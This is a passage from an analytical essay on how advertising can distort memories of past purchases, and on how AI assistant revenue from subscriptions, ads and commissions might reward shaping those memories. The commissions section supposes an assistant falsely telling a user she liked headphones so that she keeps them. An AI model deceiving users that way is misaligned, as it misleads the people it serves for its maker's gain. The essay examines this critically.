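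The other condition was the timing of the evaluation. If source confusion causes the effect, it should be weaker straight after reading, when people can still recall that their image of the popcorn came from an advertisement, and stronger after a week. Braun's orange juice results do not fully fit this pattern, because the advertising reduced accuracy on the first day. But her students had a real taste to confuse with the advertisement, while most of the popcorn readers had only the advertisement and any popcorn they had eaten at home.

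Montgomery said that people who falsely believed they had tried the popcorn evaluated it much as others evaluated products they had really tried. Sellers would be most interested in this result, but it doesn't establish that the false belief caused the favourable attitude. A vivid description can both make popcorn sound good and make people think they have eaten it. Michael Nash, a psychologist who commented on the study for Inside Science, thought it might be a stretch to conclude that a false memory of popcorn would lead someone to buy it.

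The hotel guest could make the same kind of mistake about a terrace where she never sat. She ate breakfast at the hotel three times, so a vivid description of coffee in the morning sun might convince her that she once took her cup outside. A description of a hotel she had never visited would be less likely to have this effect.

### False features and swapped brands

Most errors about products are smaller than remembering a meeting or meal that never happened. In *Learning through Virtual Product Experience*, Schlosser (2006) ran two experiments on whether interactive displays lead people to remember features that a product does not have. In one, described in the University of Washington's *Virtual experiences can cause embellished, false memories* (2006), 173 undergraduates learned about a digital camera from a website. One version of the site let users roll the cursor over the camera and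 click on it to make things happen. The other gave the same information in still pictures and text. The students then judged whether the camera had various features, some of which it lacked.

Students who had used the interactive site were more likely to accept features the camera did not have. Schlosser proposes that people check for a feature by calling up a mental image of the camera and searching it. In her account, interaction makes the image more vivid, which makes it harder for people to tell what they saw from what they imagined. She also found that interaction could improve memory for what the site had shown. By itself, a rise in both true and false recognitions might only mean that the interactive site made students more willing to say they recognized a feature.

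Schlosser pointed out that these errors could hurt the seller, because customers who discover that the camera lacks a feature they remember are likely to feel misled and be less inclined to buy it. An error about a past experience carries less of this risk. The guest cannot return to last September's buffet to check, so a hotel could keep benefiting from her mistake unless she finds an old message or photograph or has breakfast there again.

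The shopping basket experiment tested for a false memory that falls between a wrong detail and an invented event. People had filled a basket, but they had not chosen the brands that researchers later edited into the photograph. The idea came from the designer Aza Raskin, who suggested in 2010, long before AI tools made this kind of editing easy, that social networks might replace the brands in users' personal photos with those of advertisers. Hellenthal and colleagues wanted to know whether such edits would make people misremember their own choices.

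Each time participants accepted a brand, they also said whether they vividly remembered choosing it, only had a feeling that they had chosen it, or were guessing. They claimed a vivid memory for 54% of all the swapped-in brands, and for 80% of the brands that had stayed the same. The 54% is much higher than the 16% for Bugs Bunny, but these participants needed to change only one item in their memory of a real event. They had filled the basket nine days earlier and handled similar products, and the photograph showed them standing next to the result.

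People also abandoned some of these vivid memories when asked about their source. They placed only 32% of the swapped-in brands in the original basket, so at least two fifths of the "remember" answers must have changed within the same session.

Having to price each item also made participants study the photograph more closely than people usually would. In an earlier study, Hellenthal, Knott and Howe used edited Facebook photographs in which the participants did not appear, and did not tell them to attend to the brands. Fewer people accepted the wrong brands in that study, but the effect was still reliable.

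The rise in liking for falsely remembered brands calls for similar caution. Hellenthal and colleagues argued that seeing the brands again did not cause it, since that should have raised the ratings of rejected brands too. But their direct comparison of accepted and rejected brands used only about half the participants, because 40% had accepted all four swapped-in brands and 10% had accepted none. People also rated the brands 10 to 15 minutes after the memory questions, so those who had said they chose a brand may have rated it higher to be consistent. Collecting the ratings before asking about memory could test this.

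### Remembering, believing or neither

Memory implantation experiments, such as those about getting lost in a shopping mall, show in more detail how people respond to invented events, because participants' accounts contain more information than a confidence rating. Researchers often present the false event as a relative's recollection.

Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, applied a single coding system to the accounts from all eight studies. According to PsyBlog's *The Most Shocking Fact About False Memories* (2022), about 30% of people remembered the false event, and another 23% showed some signs of remembering it but didn't meet the standard for a memory. That 23% is the nearest available count of people who believed the event happened but didn't remember it. The remaining 47% showed no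 signs of remembering it.

The rate of false memories depended heavily on the method. Scoboria and colleagues report that it reached 46.1% when researchers included details from each participant's life in the suggestion and had participants imagine the event, but did not show them a photograph of it. Advertisers have long asked people to imagine things, but they have rarely been able to add true details about each person's childhood.

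Brewin and Andrews reached a more sceptical conclusion from much of the same literature. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* found that 47% of participants in implantation studies had some recollective experience of the false event, while 15% had full memories. Despite their scepticism, their 47% figure is higher than the 30% in the mega-analysis. Both sides agree that a sizeable minority experience something like remembering, and they disagree mainly about how complete that experience must be to count as a false memory.

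Critics of the review replied that its averages included experimental conditions designed to produce few false memories. They also objected that it treated imagination studies as failed attempts to implant memories, when most of these studies aimed only to change confidence. Critics also argued that Brewin and Andrews had never justified their focus on full memories and had neglected belief, which can affect behaviour without any recollection. Wade et al. (2018) agreed that researchers should report memories and beliefs separately. They cited a shopping mall study in which people rated their false memories, but not their false beliefs, as feeling similar to real memories.

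The choice of test can matter as much as the definition. Loftus describes a study in which people watched a video about drunk driving and later imagined a scene that was not in it, in which a driver refuses to get out of the car when a policeman asks. In free recall, 15% mentioned the imagined details, but 41% accepted them when the researchers presented them in a recognition test. The advertising experiments mostly asked people about events or brands that the researchers named, so free recall might well have produced lower numbers there too.

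Recent work gives more reason for caution. In 2023, researchers repeated the shopping mall experiment with 123 people and judged that 35% had formed false memories. Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* reports that Andrews and Brewin's reanalysis linked half of these accounts to times when people really had been lost, and found that none described an entirely false memory. Many people did not recall being lost at all, and others were very unsure about the suggested details. *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025) concludes that completely false memories are not easy to implant and warns psychologists not to overstate how far such findings generalise.

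This criticism weakens the case that advertising can invent a whole experience, since implantation is much more forceful than a magazine advertisement. In a related point about the earlier review, The Psychologist noted that the method with the strongest effects is also the most invasive and the least like normal life. But the criticism does less to rule out advertising that adds to a real memory. The people who had been lost somewhere else, but came to remember it happening in the mall, had combined a true memory with a false suggestion. A person who has eaten one kind of popcorn, or stayed at one hotel, also has a true memory that an advertisement could add to.

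Believing that something happened, even without remembering it, may also be enough to change what people choose. Loftus and her colleagues told participants that a computer program had analysed their answers and found that they had once been sick as children after eating hard-boiled eggs or dill pickles. Loftus reports that participants grew more confident that they had been sick, and that those who accepted the story said they would be less likely to eat the food at an imagined barbecue. Alda, who had dismissed Bugs Bunny, became more confident that eggs had once made him sick. He turned down eggs at a picnic about an hour later, although Loftus conceded that he could have had many other reasons.

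## What a seller gains when an experience is remembered as better

A guest's flattering memory is worth money to a hotel only if it affects what she does next. Some of the best evidence that it does comes from *What to Do on Spring Break?* (Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues, 2003), which followed 41 students before, during and after their spring vacations. The students first predicted how much they would enjoy the trip. While away, they carried handheld computers that beeped at seven random moments a day, and rated how they felt at each beep. Four weeks after the trip they rated how much they had enjoyed it, and about a week later they said whether they would take the same vacation again.

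The students remembered the trip as more enjoyable than they had rated it at the time, but they also remembered more unpleasant feelings than they had recorded. When Wirtz and colleagues analysed the students' predictions, their ratings during the trip and their later memories together, only the memories directly predicted the wish to go again. Enjoyment during the trip still mattered indirectly, because students who had a better time also remembered a better time.

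Nobody altered these memories, so the study can't show that improving a memory would make someone repeat a trip. The students also only had to say what they wanted, not book anything. The last two questionnaires both asked for an overall verdict, so a student's general attitude to the trip could have influenced both answers.

An earlier experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, which Wirtz and colleagues describe, comes closer to showing that how people remember an experience affects their willingness to repeat it. Participants held a hand in icy water in two trials, one of which lasted longer but ended less painfully. People tend to judge an episode afterwards by its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to its length. Participants were more willing to repeat the trial they remembered as less painful than the one their ratings at the time suggested was less painful, even after the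 researchers had explained the difference.

Remembered utility is Kahneman's term for the value a person assigns to an experience in retrospect. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)*, a paper on heroin and cocaine, quotes a definition in which remembered utility determines whether a past situation "should now be approached or avoided". A seller who wants repeat business can therefore either provide a better experience or improve the customer's memory of the one already provided.

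Schwarz and Xu (2011) argue in *Why don't we learn from poor choices?* that going back often fails to correct disappointed customers' memories, because people's expectations, choices and memories are consistent with one another, which obscures what the experience was actually like. But a fond memory doesn't always lead to another sale. Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* that people sometimes pass up a pleasant experience to protect a pleasant memory. A couple may avoid their honeymoon hotel for that reason.

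### Advertising to people who know their memories are unreliable

In his dissertation, *Essays in applied microeconomics* (2005), the economist Jesse Shapiro modeled how a seller could profit from customers' limited memories. He proposed that these limits explain why familiar brands advertise so heavily to people who already know the product.

Shapiro assumes that people remember their experiences less clearly than they lived them, and that advertising can take advantage of this by improving the memory of a particular experience or by bringing the best memories to mind when the customer is choosing. The customers he describes know that a pleasant memory may be partly due to advertising, but they can't tell which of their pleasant memories are. They can trust an unpleasant memory more. Shapiro told Chicago Booth that a remembered terrible experience "must be real, because it can't be the result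 of advertising".

An invented example shows why advertising can still pay. Suppose half of all hotels are good. A stay goes well 80% of the time at a good hotel and 40% of the time at a bad one. Each of 100 guests has stayed at a hotel once and must decide whether to return. Another stay costs €55 and is worth €100 to the guest if the hotel is good and nothing if it is bad, so a guest should return only if she thinks the hotel is more than 55% likely to be good.

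Without advertising, 60 of the 100 guests have a good stay and remember it as good. Of these, 40 were at good hotels, so a guest who remembers a good stay should put the chance that her hotel is good at 40/60, or 0.67. If advertising after the stay turns half of the bad experiences into good memories, 80 guests remember a good stay, 45 of whom were at good hotels, and the chance falls to 45/80, or 0.56. A guest who remembers a bad stay should put the chance at 0.25 in both cases.

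| Invented figures for 100 guests | No advertising | Advertising after the stay |
|---|---|---|
| Guests with a good memory | 60 | 80 |
| Chance the hotel is good, after a good memory | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Chance the hotel is good, after a bad memory | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Guests who return | 60 | 80 |
| Returning guests whose hotel is good | 40 | 45 |
| Hotels' revenue from returning guests | €3,300 | €4,400 |
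| Guests' total gain after paying | €700 | €100 |

The share of guests who return rises from 60% to 80%, even though every guest correctly allows for the advertising. A good memory is now weaker evidence, but still just strong enough to justify another stay. All 20 of the extra returning guests had a bad stay, 15 of them at a bad hotel. Together they pay €1,100 for stays worth €500 to them, an average loss of €30 each.

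This result depends on the price. At €60, a guest would need to put the chance above 0.60. No careful guest would return after advertising, whereas 60 would have returned without it. Quietly stopping the advertisements would not help the hotel, because guests who assumed that it still advertised would keep distrusting their good memories. Guests who made no allowance for advertising would be more profitable. After a good memory, they would put the chance at 0.67, so 80 of them would return even at €60.

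It is unclear whether real customers make this allowance. The misled students in Braun's experiment were confident, which fits the assumption that people can't tell which of their memories have changed, but careful and careless people would both behave this way.

### Experienced customers and bursts of advertising

Shapiro predicts that some kinds of advertising will increase as customers gain experience. People with many memories of a product rely more on those memories, so a seller gains more by influencing what they recall. He also predicts that one advertisement can make the next more effective, which is the opposite of what economists would expect if advertisements only informed people.

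The hotel example shows both predictions if each guest has stayed twice. At €55, a guest returns only if both memories are good, because one bad memory lowers the chance that the hotel is good to 0.4 or less. Without advertising, 40% of guests have two good memories. Advertising after one stay raises this to 50%, and advertising after both raises it to 65%. The second advertisement adds more than the first (15 percentage points rather than 10) because improving one memory doesn't bring a guest back if the other is still bad.

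If the hotel can afford only one advertisement per guest on average, more guests return when it reaches half of them twice (52.5%) than when it reaches all of them once (50%). Shapiro uses the same reasoning to explain "pulsing", the common practice of alternating heavy and light advertising.

A single advertisement also has less effect on guests with more memories, adding 20 points among those who have stayed once but only 10 among those who have stayed twice. Influencing all of a guest's memories at once adds 25 points among those who have stayed twice. This kind of influence resembles a shop display, which customers see as they decide. An assistant's travel plan would be closer to the display, while a review it drafts soon after a stay would be closer to an advertisement about one experience.

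Shapiro tested his predictions on purchases of Heinz ketchup, using a database that linked households' shopping to the advertising they saw at home and in shops. Television advertisements had more effect on households that had already seen one, and their frequency rose and fell sharply, as in pulsing. Displays worked better on experienced customers than on inexperienced ones, and among experienced customers they were more effective than television advertising.

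These results fit the model, but they are weak evidence that anyone misremembered the ketchup, because the database contained no measure of memory. Households that had seen one Heinz advertisement might have responded more to the second because they already differed from other households, for example by paying more attention to television. Large memory errors are also unlikely with ketchup, because customers can soon taste it again.

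Sahni (2011), in *Effect of Temporal Spacing between Advertising Exposures*, avoided the problem of differing households by randomising who saw online advertisements and when. People were more likely to buy if the advertisements were spread out than if they were bunched together. This is evidence against very tight bursts, but it doesn't rule out Shapiro's idea that a seller should reach some people repeatedly and others not at all.

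Advertising can also work through memory without distorting it. Bordalo, Burro and colleagues propose in *Ads as Cues* (2025) that an advertisement reminds people of the pleasure a product once gave them. They predict stronger effects on habitual buyers, as Shapiro does for displays, and found support in purchase data for 20 heavily advertised types of product. Ketchup buyers could therefore have responded to displays because they accurately remembered liking ketchup.

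The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a large randomised trial of car insurance advertising by Sahni and Yifan Yang, in which advertisements increased visits to the advertiser's website and interfered with recall of other brands. *The Effects of Ads on Beliefs and Implications for Consumer Search* (Dubé, Morozov and colleagues, 2026) estimates that most of the effect of display advertisements comes from making a product visible, and a smaller but significant share from changing people's beliefs about price and quality. A rise in sales after advertising is therefore weak evidence that customers' memories of their own experiences have changed.

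### Selective reminders and high prices

In the hotel example, false memories stop being profitable at high prices because they make every good memory less believable. Reminders of real events don't have this drawback. *Memory Manipulation* (Leung, 2026) models a seller who makes favourable memories more likely to come to mind and unfavourable ones less likely, without changing their content. The buyer knows the seller is doing this and corrects for it.

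Leung proves that such a seller cannot change the average buyer's belief. In the hotel example, too, guests assign their hotel an average chance of 0.5 of being good, with or without advertising. But in Leung's model the seller can change the distribution of beliefs so that more people are very confident the product is good. Only very confident people buy at a high price, so sales rise at high prices, but they must fall at some lower prices. If the product is also expensive to make, the seller's best price goes up.

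The effect of the reminders depends on how many memories a buyer has. A buyer with few may recall nothing good even when reminded, and sensibly conclude that there was little good to recall, so the reminders backfire. A buyer with many can become nearly certain that a bad product is good. She allows for the unfavourable memories she has probably failed to recall, but she doesn't know how many there are, and her allowance grows too slowly to offset the favourable memories she does recall.

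These results about confident buyers depend on an assumption about how the number of memories varies between people. In some of Leung's numerical examples without this assumption, selective reminders made strongly favourable beliefs less common. The supporting evidence is also indirect. Leung cites a field experiment in which people aged 65 and over made up 5% of a retailer's customers but accounted for 40% of the effect of its advertising. Older people probably have more memories of a shop, but they differ from younger customers in many other ways. Leung also cites research in which emotional television advertisements for cars raised sales more for expensive models than for cheap ones.

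If Leung is right, an expensive hotel with thoughtful regular guests would do better to remind them of a real dinner on the terrace than to make them misremember the buffet. A regulator looking only for false statements would miss that kind of reminder.

### What the guest loses

The €30 average loss in the example includes only what the guests themselves lose. Advertising would also reduce the number of guests who remember a bad stay, and could warn others in a review, from 40 of the 100 to 20. Readers of the reviews would then see too few complaints and may not know how much to correct for this.

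Hotels would also have less reason to improve. Without advertising, a good hotel wins back 80% of its guests and a bad one 40%. With advertising, the figures are 90% and 70%, which halves the good hotel's advantage. An owner might reasonably decide that a better breakfast was no longer worth the expense.

A hotel guest who has forgotten that the buffet was empty is unlikely to ask for a refund, and if she does complain, she will have trouble saying what went wrong. She loses the most when her memory changes soon after the stay, while the hotel might still have compensated her.

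The guest's loss may not be only financial. *The normativity of memory modification* (Liao and Sandberg, 2008) lists truthfulness and self-knowledge among the concerns raised by technologies for changing memories, along with agency and whether people react appropriately to what happened to them. Misremembering a detail about breakfast hardly threatens a guest's self-knowledge, but she loses more if she comes to remember an unhappy family holiday as a happy one, because she may have had good reason to be angry or to apologise.

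### Could a happier memory be a benefit?

Remembering a holiday is itself an enjoyable experience. Shardlow and colleagues quote Kahneman's view that the pleasures and pains of remembering "must surely be counted", and cite a study in which people gave up money to recall happy events. Researchers quoted by the Association for Psychological Science suggest that people may go on holiday partly because anticipation and recollection last longer than the trip. On this view, an advertisement that improves the memory of a holiday gives the traveller some of what she paid for.

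Shardlow and colleagues tried to measure how much memories matter compared with experiences. They asked 325 people to imagine a painful medical treatment that lasted either one hour, which they would remember, or ten hours, which they would never remember. About 12% preferred the ten forgotten hours when the treatment was still to come, and about 34% did when it was already over. A substantial minority would apparently rather have suffered ten times as long than live with the memory. The treatments were imaginary and participants had no option to state no preference, but the result is still a reason to take the value of a pleasant memory seriously.

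The guest in the example is better off only if the false memory gives her more than €30 of pleasure, the amount of her average loss, and she probably won't think about it often enough for that. *Forgetting to remember our experiences* (2017) reports that people greatly overestimate how much they will look back on their experiences, because past events gradually stop coming to mind. A guest may hardly think about last September's breakfast until she is choosing a hotel, which is when an error about it costs her money. Terence Mitchell, who studied rosy memories of holidays, warned that such memories may help explain why people repeat their mistakes.

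If she has no further decision to make, however, it is difficult to argue that a better memory harms her. Suppose the hotel has closed, nobody will rely on her review, and she now remembers a dull anniversary dinner there as a lovely one. She has lost no money as a result. Her account of her life is slightly less true, but the spring break study suggests that it was never fully accurate.

An error that helps the seller might still leave the guest better off if it made her next stay more enjoyable. The example assumes that it doesn't. If expecting a generous breakfast makes her enjoy an average one more, her loss would be smaller than €30 and could disappear. Shapiro considers it unresolved whether advertising makes people enjoy products more, and sees the answer as critical for deciding how to regulate advertising.

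Philosophers who defend memory modification mostly have in mind people who choose it for themselves. Liao and Sandberg conclude that its use is up to the individual, provided that she does not harm herself or others in certain ways and has no duty to keep the memory. Racine and Affleck (2016), in *Changing Memories*, argue that ethical concerns should not override individual decisions about using memory modification in clinical care. A patient who wants relief from a traumatic memory has weighed what she might lose, but the hotel guest doesn't know she might lose anything. Zawadzki (2023) adds that the ethics of changing a memory depends heavily on the person's social context. In the guest's case, that context would include the hotel's profit from her mistake.

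If a hotel honestly asked a guest for permission to reshape her memory of her stay, the request would probably weaken the effect, because warnings make people less susceptible to misleading information about the past.

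## How AI assistants earn money and what each source of revenue rewards

A hotel gains directly when a guest has a flattering memory of her stay, but the company behind her AI assistant gains only if that memory affects one of the company's sources of revenue. These companies earn money from subscriptions, usage fees, advertisements beside answers, and commissions on purchases. Some also use chats to choose which advertisements people see on other services.

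| Source of revenue | What the company counts | Who pays | Would a rosier memory of a past purchase raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Paying accounts and renewals | The user or her employer | Hardly, unless the purchase was the assistant itself |
| Advertisements beside answers | Views, clicks, and purchases after a click | The advertiser | Sometimes, if it makes her more likely to click or buy |
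| Commissions | Completed purchases | The seller | Yes, if she makes a purchase she would otherwise have skipped, or keeps something she would have returned |
| Chats used to target advertising elsewhere | Views, clicks and purchases on other services | The advertiser | Only a little, because a complaint can be as useful as praise |

The answers in the last column are inferences from how the payments work. No company appears to have published anything connecting its revenue to what users remember.

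### Subscriptions and usage fees

A subscriber to an AI assistant pays the same monthly fee whether or not she returns to a hotel, so the fee gives the assistant's maker no direct reason to care how she remembers the hotel's breakfast. According to Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026, the company earns its revenue from subscriptions to its assistant, Claude, and from contracts with businesses.

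Her memory of the assistant itself is an exception. When she decides whether to renew, she is judging a product she has already used, so she is more likely to keep paying if she remembers its travel plans as better than they were. If the assistant cheerfully mentions last year's trip, which it helped plan, that could improve her opinion of both the hotel and the assistant.

Businesses also pay model makers by usage to build their own services. A hotel chain, for example, could build a chatbot for its guests. The model maker would charge for the amount of text the chatbot handles, whatever the guests remember. But the hotel chain would write the chatbot's instructions, and it gains when guests remember their stays favorably. The incentive to reshape memories therefore depends on who runs the assistant as well as on how the model maker earns money.

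### Advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. The first test included only logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The more expensive plans have no ads. People on the Free plan can turn ads off, but they get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

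OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 31 August 2026) announced that advertising had reached an annual rate of $1 billion. An annual rate scales up recent revenue to a full year, so it is not money already earned. *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief financial officer, the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day on 30 November. The rate may well fall after the holidays.

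Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income. Even at the Cyber Monday rate of $3 billion a year, it would be about 6% of the annualized revenue reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). That is $2.50 per year for each of the 1.2 billion people whom ChatGPT reaches each week. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*, reports that the company projects $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030.

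OpenAI selects advertisements by "expected relevance and outcomes", according to its help page for users, *Ads in ChatGPT*. The system uses the current conversation, the advertisement, the page it links to, and "context hints", which are advertisers' descriptions of conversations where their products might be relevant. A hotel, for example, could describe conversations in which people are planning a second visit to its city.

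If a user has turned on personalisation, the system can also use her past chats, stored memory and the advertisements she has hidden or clicked. A stored note that she liked the hotel's breakfast could therefore help select an advertisement months later, even if the note is wrong. Users can turn off this use of past chats and stored memory without turning off advertisements. OpenAI says advertisers never see the chats or the notes, and receive only totals such as the number of clicks.

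### What advertisers pay for

Advertisers can pay OpenAI for views or for clicks. They can also ask it to show their ads to people who are likely to buy, though they usually still pay per click. OpenAI can learn who buys through a pixel, a piece of code on the advertiser's website that reports what visitors do after clicking. Advertisers can also send this information from their own servers through the Conversions API. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) says that these measurements help to build systems "accountable to real outcomes rather than impressions alone".

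An advertising system counts a booking as an outcome whether or not the guest remembers her last stay accurately. If people who describe a past holiday warmly go on to book more often, the system could learn to show them more hotel advertisements. This could happen without anyone at OpenAI thinking about memory. But the system would only be finding people who already have rosy memories, without changing what they remember.

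A rosier memory may also earn OpenAI less than one might expect because of how the company prices ads. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and recommends that advertisers paying by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. The guide doesn't give a formula, but in a common version of such an auction, each advertiser's score is its maximum bid multiplied by the estimated chance of a click. The advertiser with the highest score wins and pays just enough per click to match the runner-up's score.

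Suppose two hotels compete for one ad slot below an assistant's answer. Hotel A bids $4 per click and Hotel B bids $5, but people are more likely to click on Hotel A's ad.

| Invented figures | At first | People remember Hotel A more fondly | People remember both hotels more fondly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click on Hotel A | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Chance of a click on Hotel B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.98% |
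| Price Hotel A pays per click | $3.50 | $2.50 | $3.50 |
| Clicks per 1,000 views | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| OpenAI's revenue per 1,000 views | $35 | $35 | $49 |

When people remember only Hotel A more fondly, the hotel gets four more clicks for the same total price, and OpenAI earns no more. OpenAI's revenue rises only when the runner-up also becomes more attractive, so it would gain more from making people feel warmly about travel in general than about one hotel.

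OpenAI would, however, earn more immediately if its system had not yet detected that people were clicking on Hotel A more often, because it would still charge $3.50 for each of the 14 clicks. It could also earn more over time if hotels found the advertisements profitable and began to bid against each other. If advertisers pay for views, an extra click earns OpenAI nothing immediately. OpenAI therefore has an indirect incentive to shape memories, but the hotel would usually benefit more than OpenAI.

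### How OpenAI separates advertisements from answers

OpenAI's main promise, which it calls answer independence, is that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises the system behind this promise, which OpenAI described in October 2026. The advertising system first turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations to search for matching advertisements. A language model interprets the chat and nominates candidates. The system then checks whether each candidate is eligible and relevant, applies the advertiser's budget and OpenAI's policies, and removes duplicates.

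An auction tool, not the language model, decides which advertisement wins and what it costs. A final check can block an advertisement that is inappropriate or arrives too late. The winning advertisement appears below ChatGPT's reply, with a neutral introduction written by another model. The models, services and code that handle advertising are separate from those that write the reply, so a failure in the advertising system need not delay the reply.

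If this description is accurate, a hotel cannot pay OpenAI to have ChatGPT tell a guest that breakfast was generous. But users have to take OpenAI's word for this. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* repeats a critic's point that people cannot check for subtle changes to answers without access to the company's training data and methods. Outsiders can still compare answers given under different conditions, as the later discussion of testing explains.

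Advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, but the answers can influence which advertisements appear, because OpenAI includes them among the material that can guide personalised advertising. Suppose ChatGPT drafts a review that mistakenly praises the breakfast, though nobody paid for the praise. The hotel's paid advertisement could then appear below the review.

MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also change headlines, resize images and translate text to make an advertisement more relevant. This doesn't break the promise about answers, since the changes apply to the advertisement. But they could affect a guest's memory, because a headline that fits her own trip would be easier to confuse with her experience than a general slogan would.

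In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of another product, Sponsored Agents, which are business-sponsored chatbots that people can talk to after clicking an advertisement. A returning guest could tell a hotel's agent about the empty buffet and get a reply from a chatbot representing the hotel. Answer independence covers ChatGPT's own answers, and it would be strange to expect the same neutrality from the hotel's agent. The guest would later need to remember whether ChatGPT or the hotel's agent had told her about the terrace.

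### Commissions on purchases

Commissions tie an assistant's income most closely to what people buy. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a small fee for each completed purchase and that the fee would not affect which products ChatGPT showed. Anthropic also wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings for users from start to finish. In its February statement, Anthropic promises that users, not advertisers, will initiate these transactions, but it does not mention a fee from sellers.

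In the earlier example of 100 hotel guests, an assistant that arranged the 20 extra bookings for a 10% commission would have received €110. This assumes the guests would otherwise have stayed at home. If they would have booked another hotel through the same assistant at the same price and commission, the assistant would have earned nothing extra from their false memories.

A company that takes commissions from many sellers can still earn one if a customer switches between them, so it has less reason than any one seller to make a user remember a particular experience more favorably. It would gain if the improved memory persuaded someone to take a trip she otherwise wouldn't, or to choose a hotel that pays a higher commission. A shop with its own assistant has a stronger incentive, because it loses the sale if the customer goes elsewhere.

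Commissions also give an assistant's maker a financial interest in what happens after a purchase, because sellers commonly cancel them when a customer returns the goods. Suppose someone buys uncomfortable headphones through an assistant and asks it a week later whether to return them. If the assistant falsely tells her she was pleased with them when they arrived, it may protect both the sale and its maker's commission. An honest reason to keep them could do the same, so a conversation that prevents a return is not in itself evidence of memory shaping.

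### Chats that guide advertising elsewhere

In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise the posts and advertisements they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. The change took effect that December, but not at first in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta said it would not use conversations about certain sensitive subjects, including health, religion and politics, to choose advertisements.

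This arrangement rewards a company for learning what people want, and an unhappy memory can be as useful for that as a happy one. A guest who tells the assistant that she loved a hotel may be a good target for that hotel's ads, or for its competitors' ads if she says she will never go back. Meta gains when she talks about her holiday but has little to gain from changing her account of it.

The advertisement she sees later could still affect her memory. She might describe her stay in a chat on Monday and see a photograph of the hotel's breakfast on Instagram on Thursday. This resembles the post-experience advertising that Braun studied, except that the company chose the advertisement partly based on what she had said. She may not connect the photograph with the chat. OpenAI says that the information it uses to select advertisements stays within ChatGPT.

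### Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Google has shown advertisements since May 2025 in AI Mode, a part of Google Search where people can ask follow-up questions. *Google's ad growth slows to 10.5%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google announced it was extending these advertisements to ten more countries. Google also introduced "multiturn" advertisements in the United States, which are labelled "Sponsored" and can appear after follow-up questions.

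Multiturn advertisements could appear in the middle of a conversation about a past experience. For example, someone might ask how to describe a disappointing hotel and then where to go next time. Google says that people using AI Mode click on sponsored products in lists about as often as on unpaid ones. This could mean that the sponsored products are equally relevant, or that people pay little attention to the label. If they ignore it, they will find it harder to remember later that a description came from an advertiser.

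In January, Goldman (2026) reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* that Google had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app, its separate assistant. In June, Stan still described the chatbot as ad-free. Google has less need to earn money directly from the app because its advertising brought in about $82 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Microsoft shows advertisements inside its assistant, Copilot. According to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), Microsoft and Google can use campaigns that advertisers already run with them, so a hotel can appear beside an AI answer without preparing anything new. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, has given up advertising.

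Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, may be the assistant most closely connected to users' past purchases. Amazon said in 2024 that Rufus would show sponsored products. Amazon also sells goods, charges other sellers fees and handles returns, so it can gain when a customer keeps a product, buys it again or clicks on an advertisement for it. It could use its records of what a customer bought and when to correct a false memory of an order, but those records cannot show whether the product was any good.

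Elon Musk, the head of xAI, told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from its assistant, Grok. Paid suggestions would bring advertising closer to the answer than ChatGPT's separate cards do. Musk was describing a plan, so his statement is poor evidence of how Grok works now.

### The argument between Anthropic and OpenAI

In February 2026, as OpenAI's test began, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements. It ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, advertiser influence on answers and product placements that users had not asked for. Anthropic argued that if a user had trouble sleeping, an assistant without advertising would look for the most likely cause, but one with advertising would also have a reason to look for something to sell.

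OpenAI's separate systems partly address this concern. If the model that writes the answer has no information about the advertisers, it has no product to steer the sleepless user towards. But Anthropic also objected to advertisements that stay outside the answer, because they reward a company when people spend longer with the assistant or return more often, and the most helpful conversation may be short. Anthropic added that companies with advertising have tended to expand it over time and blur boundaries that were once clear.

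OpenAI also addresses the point about time, saying "We don't optimize for time spent" and that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. The first promise is useful because a company could measure time spent and choose not to pursue it, but it doesn't cover return visits or purchases. More conversations also give OpenAI more places for advertisements, even if nobody tunes ChatGPT to encourage more conversations.

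Subscriptions don't remove this interest entirely. People usually keep paying for services they use, so Anthropic also gains when they come back to Claude. Its claim that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" is therefore too strong. The company has less reason to care about a particular hotel, since no hotel pays to appear beside Claude's answers.

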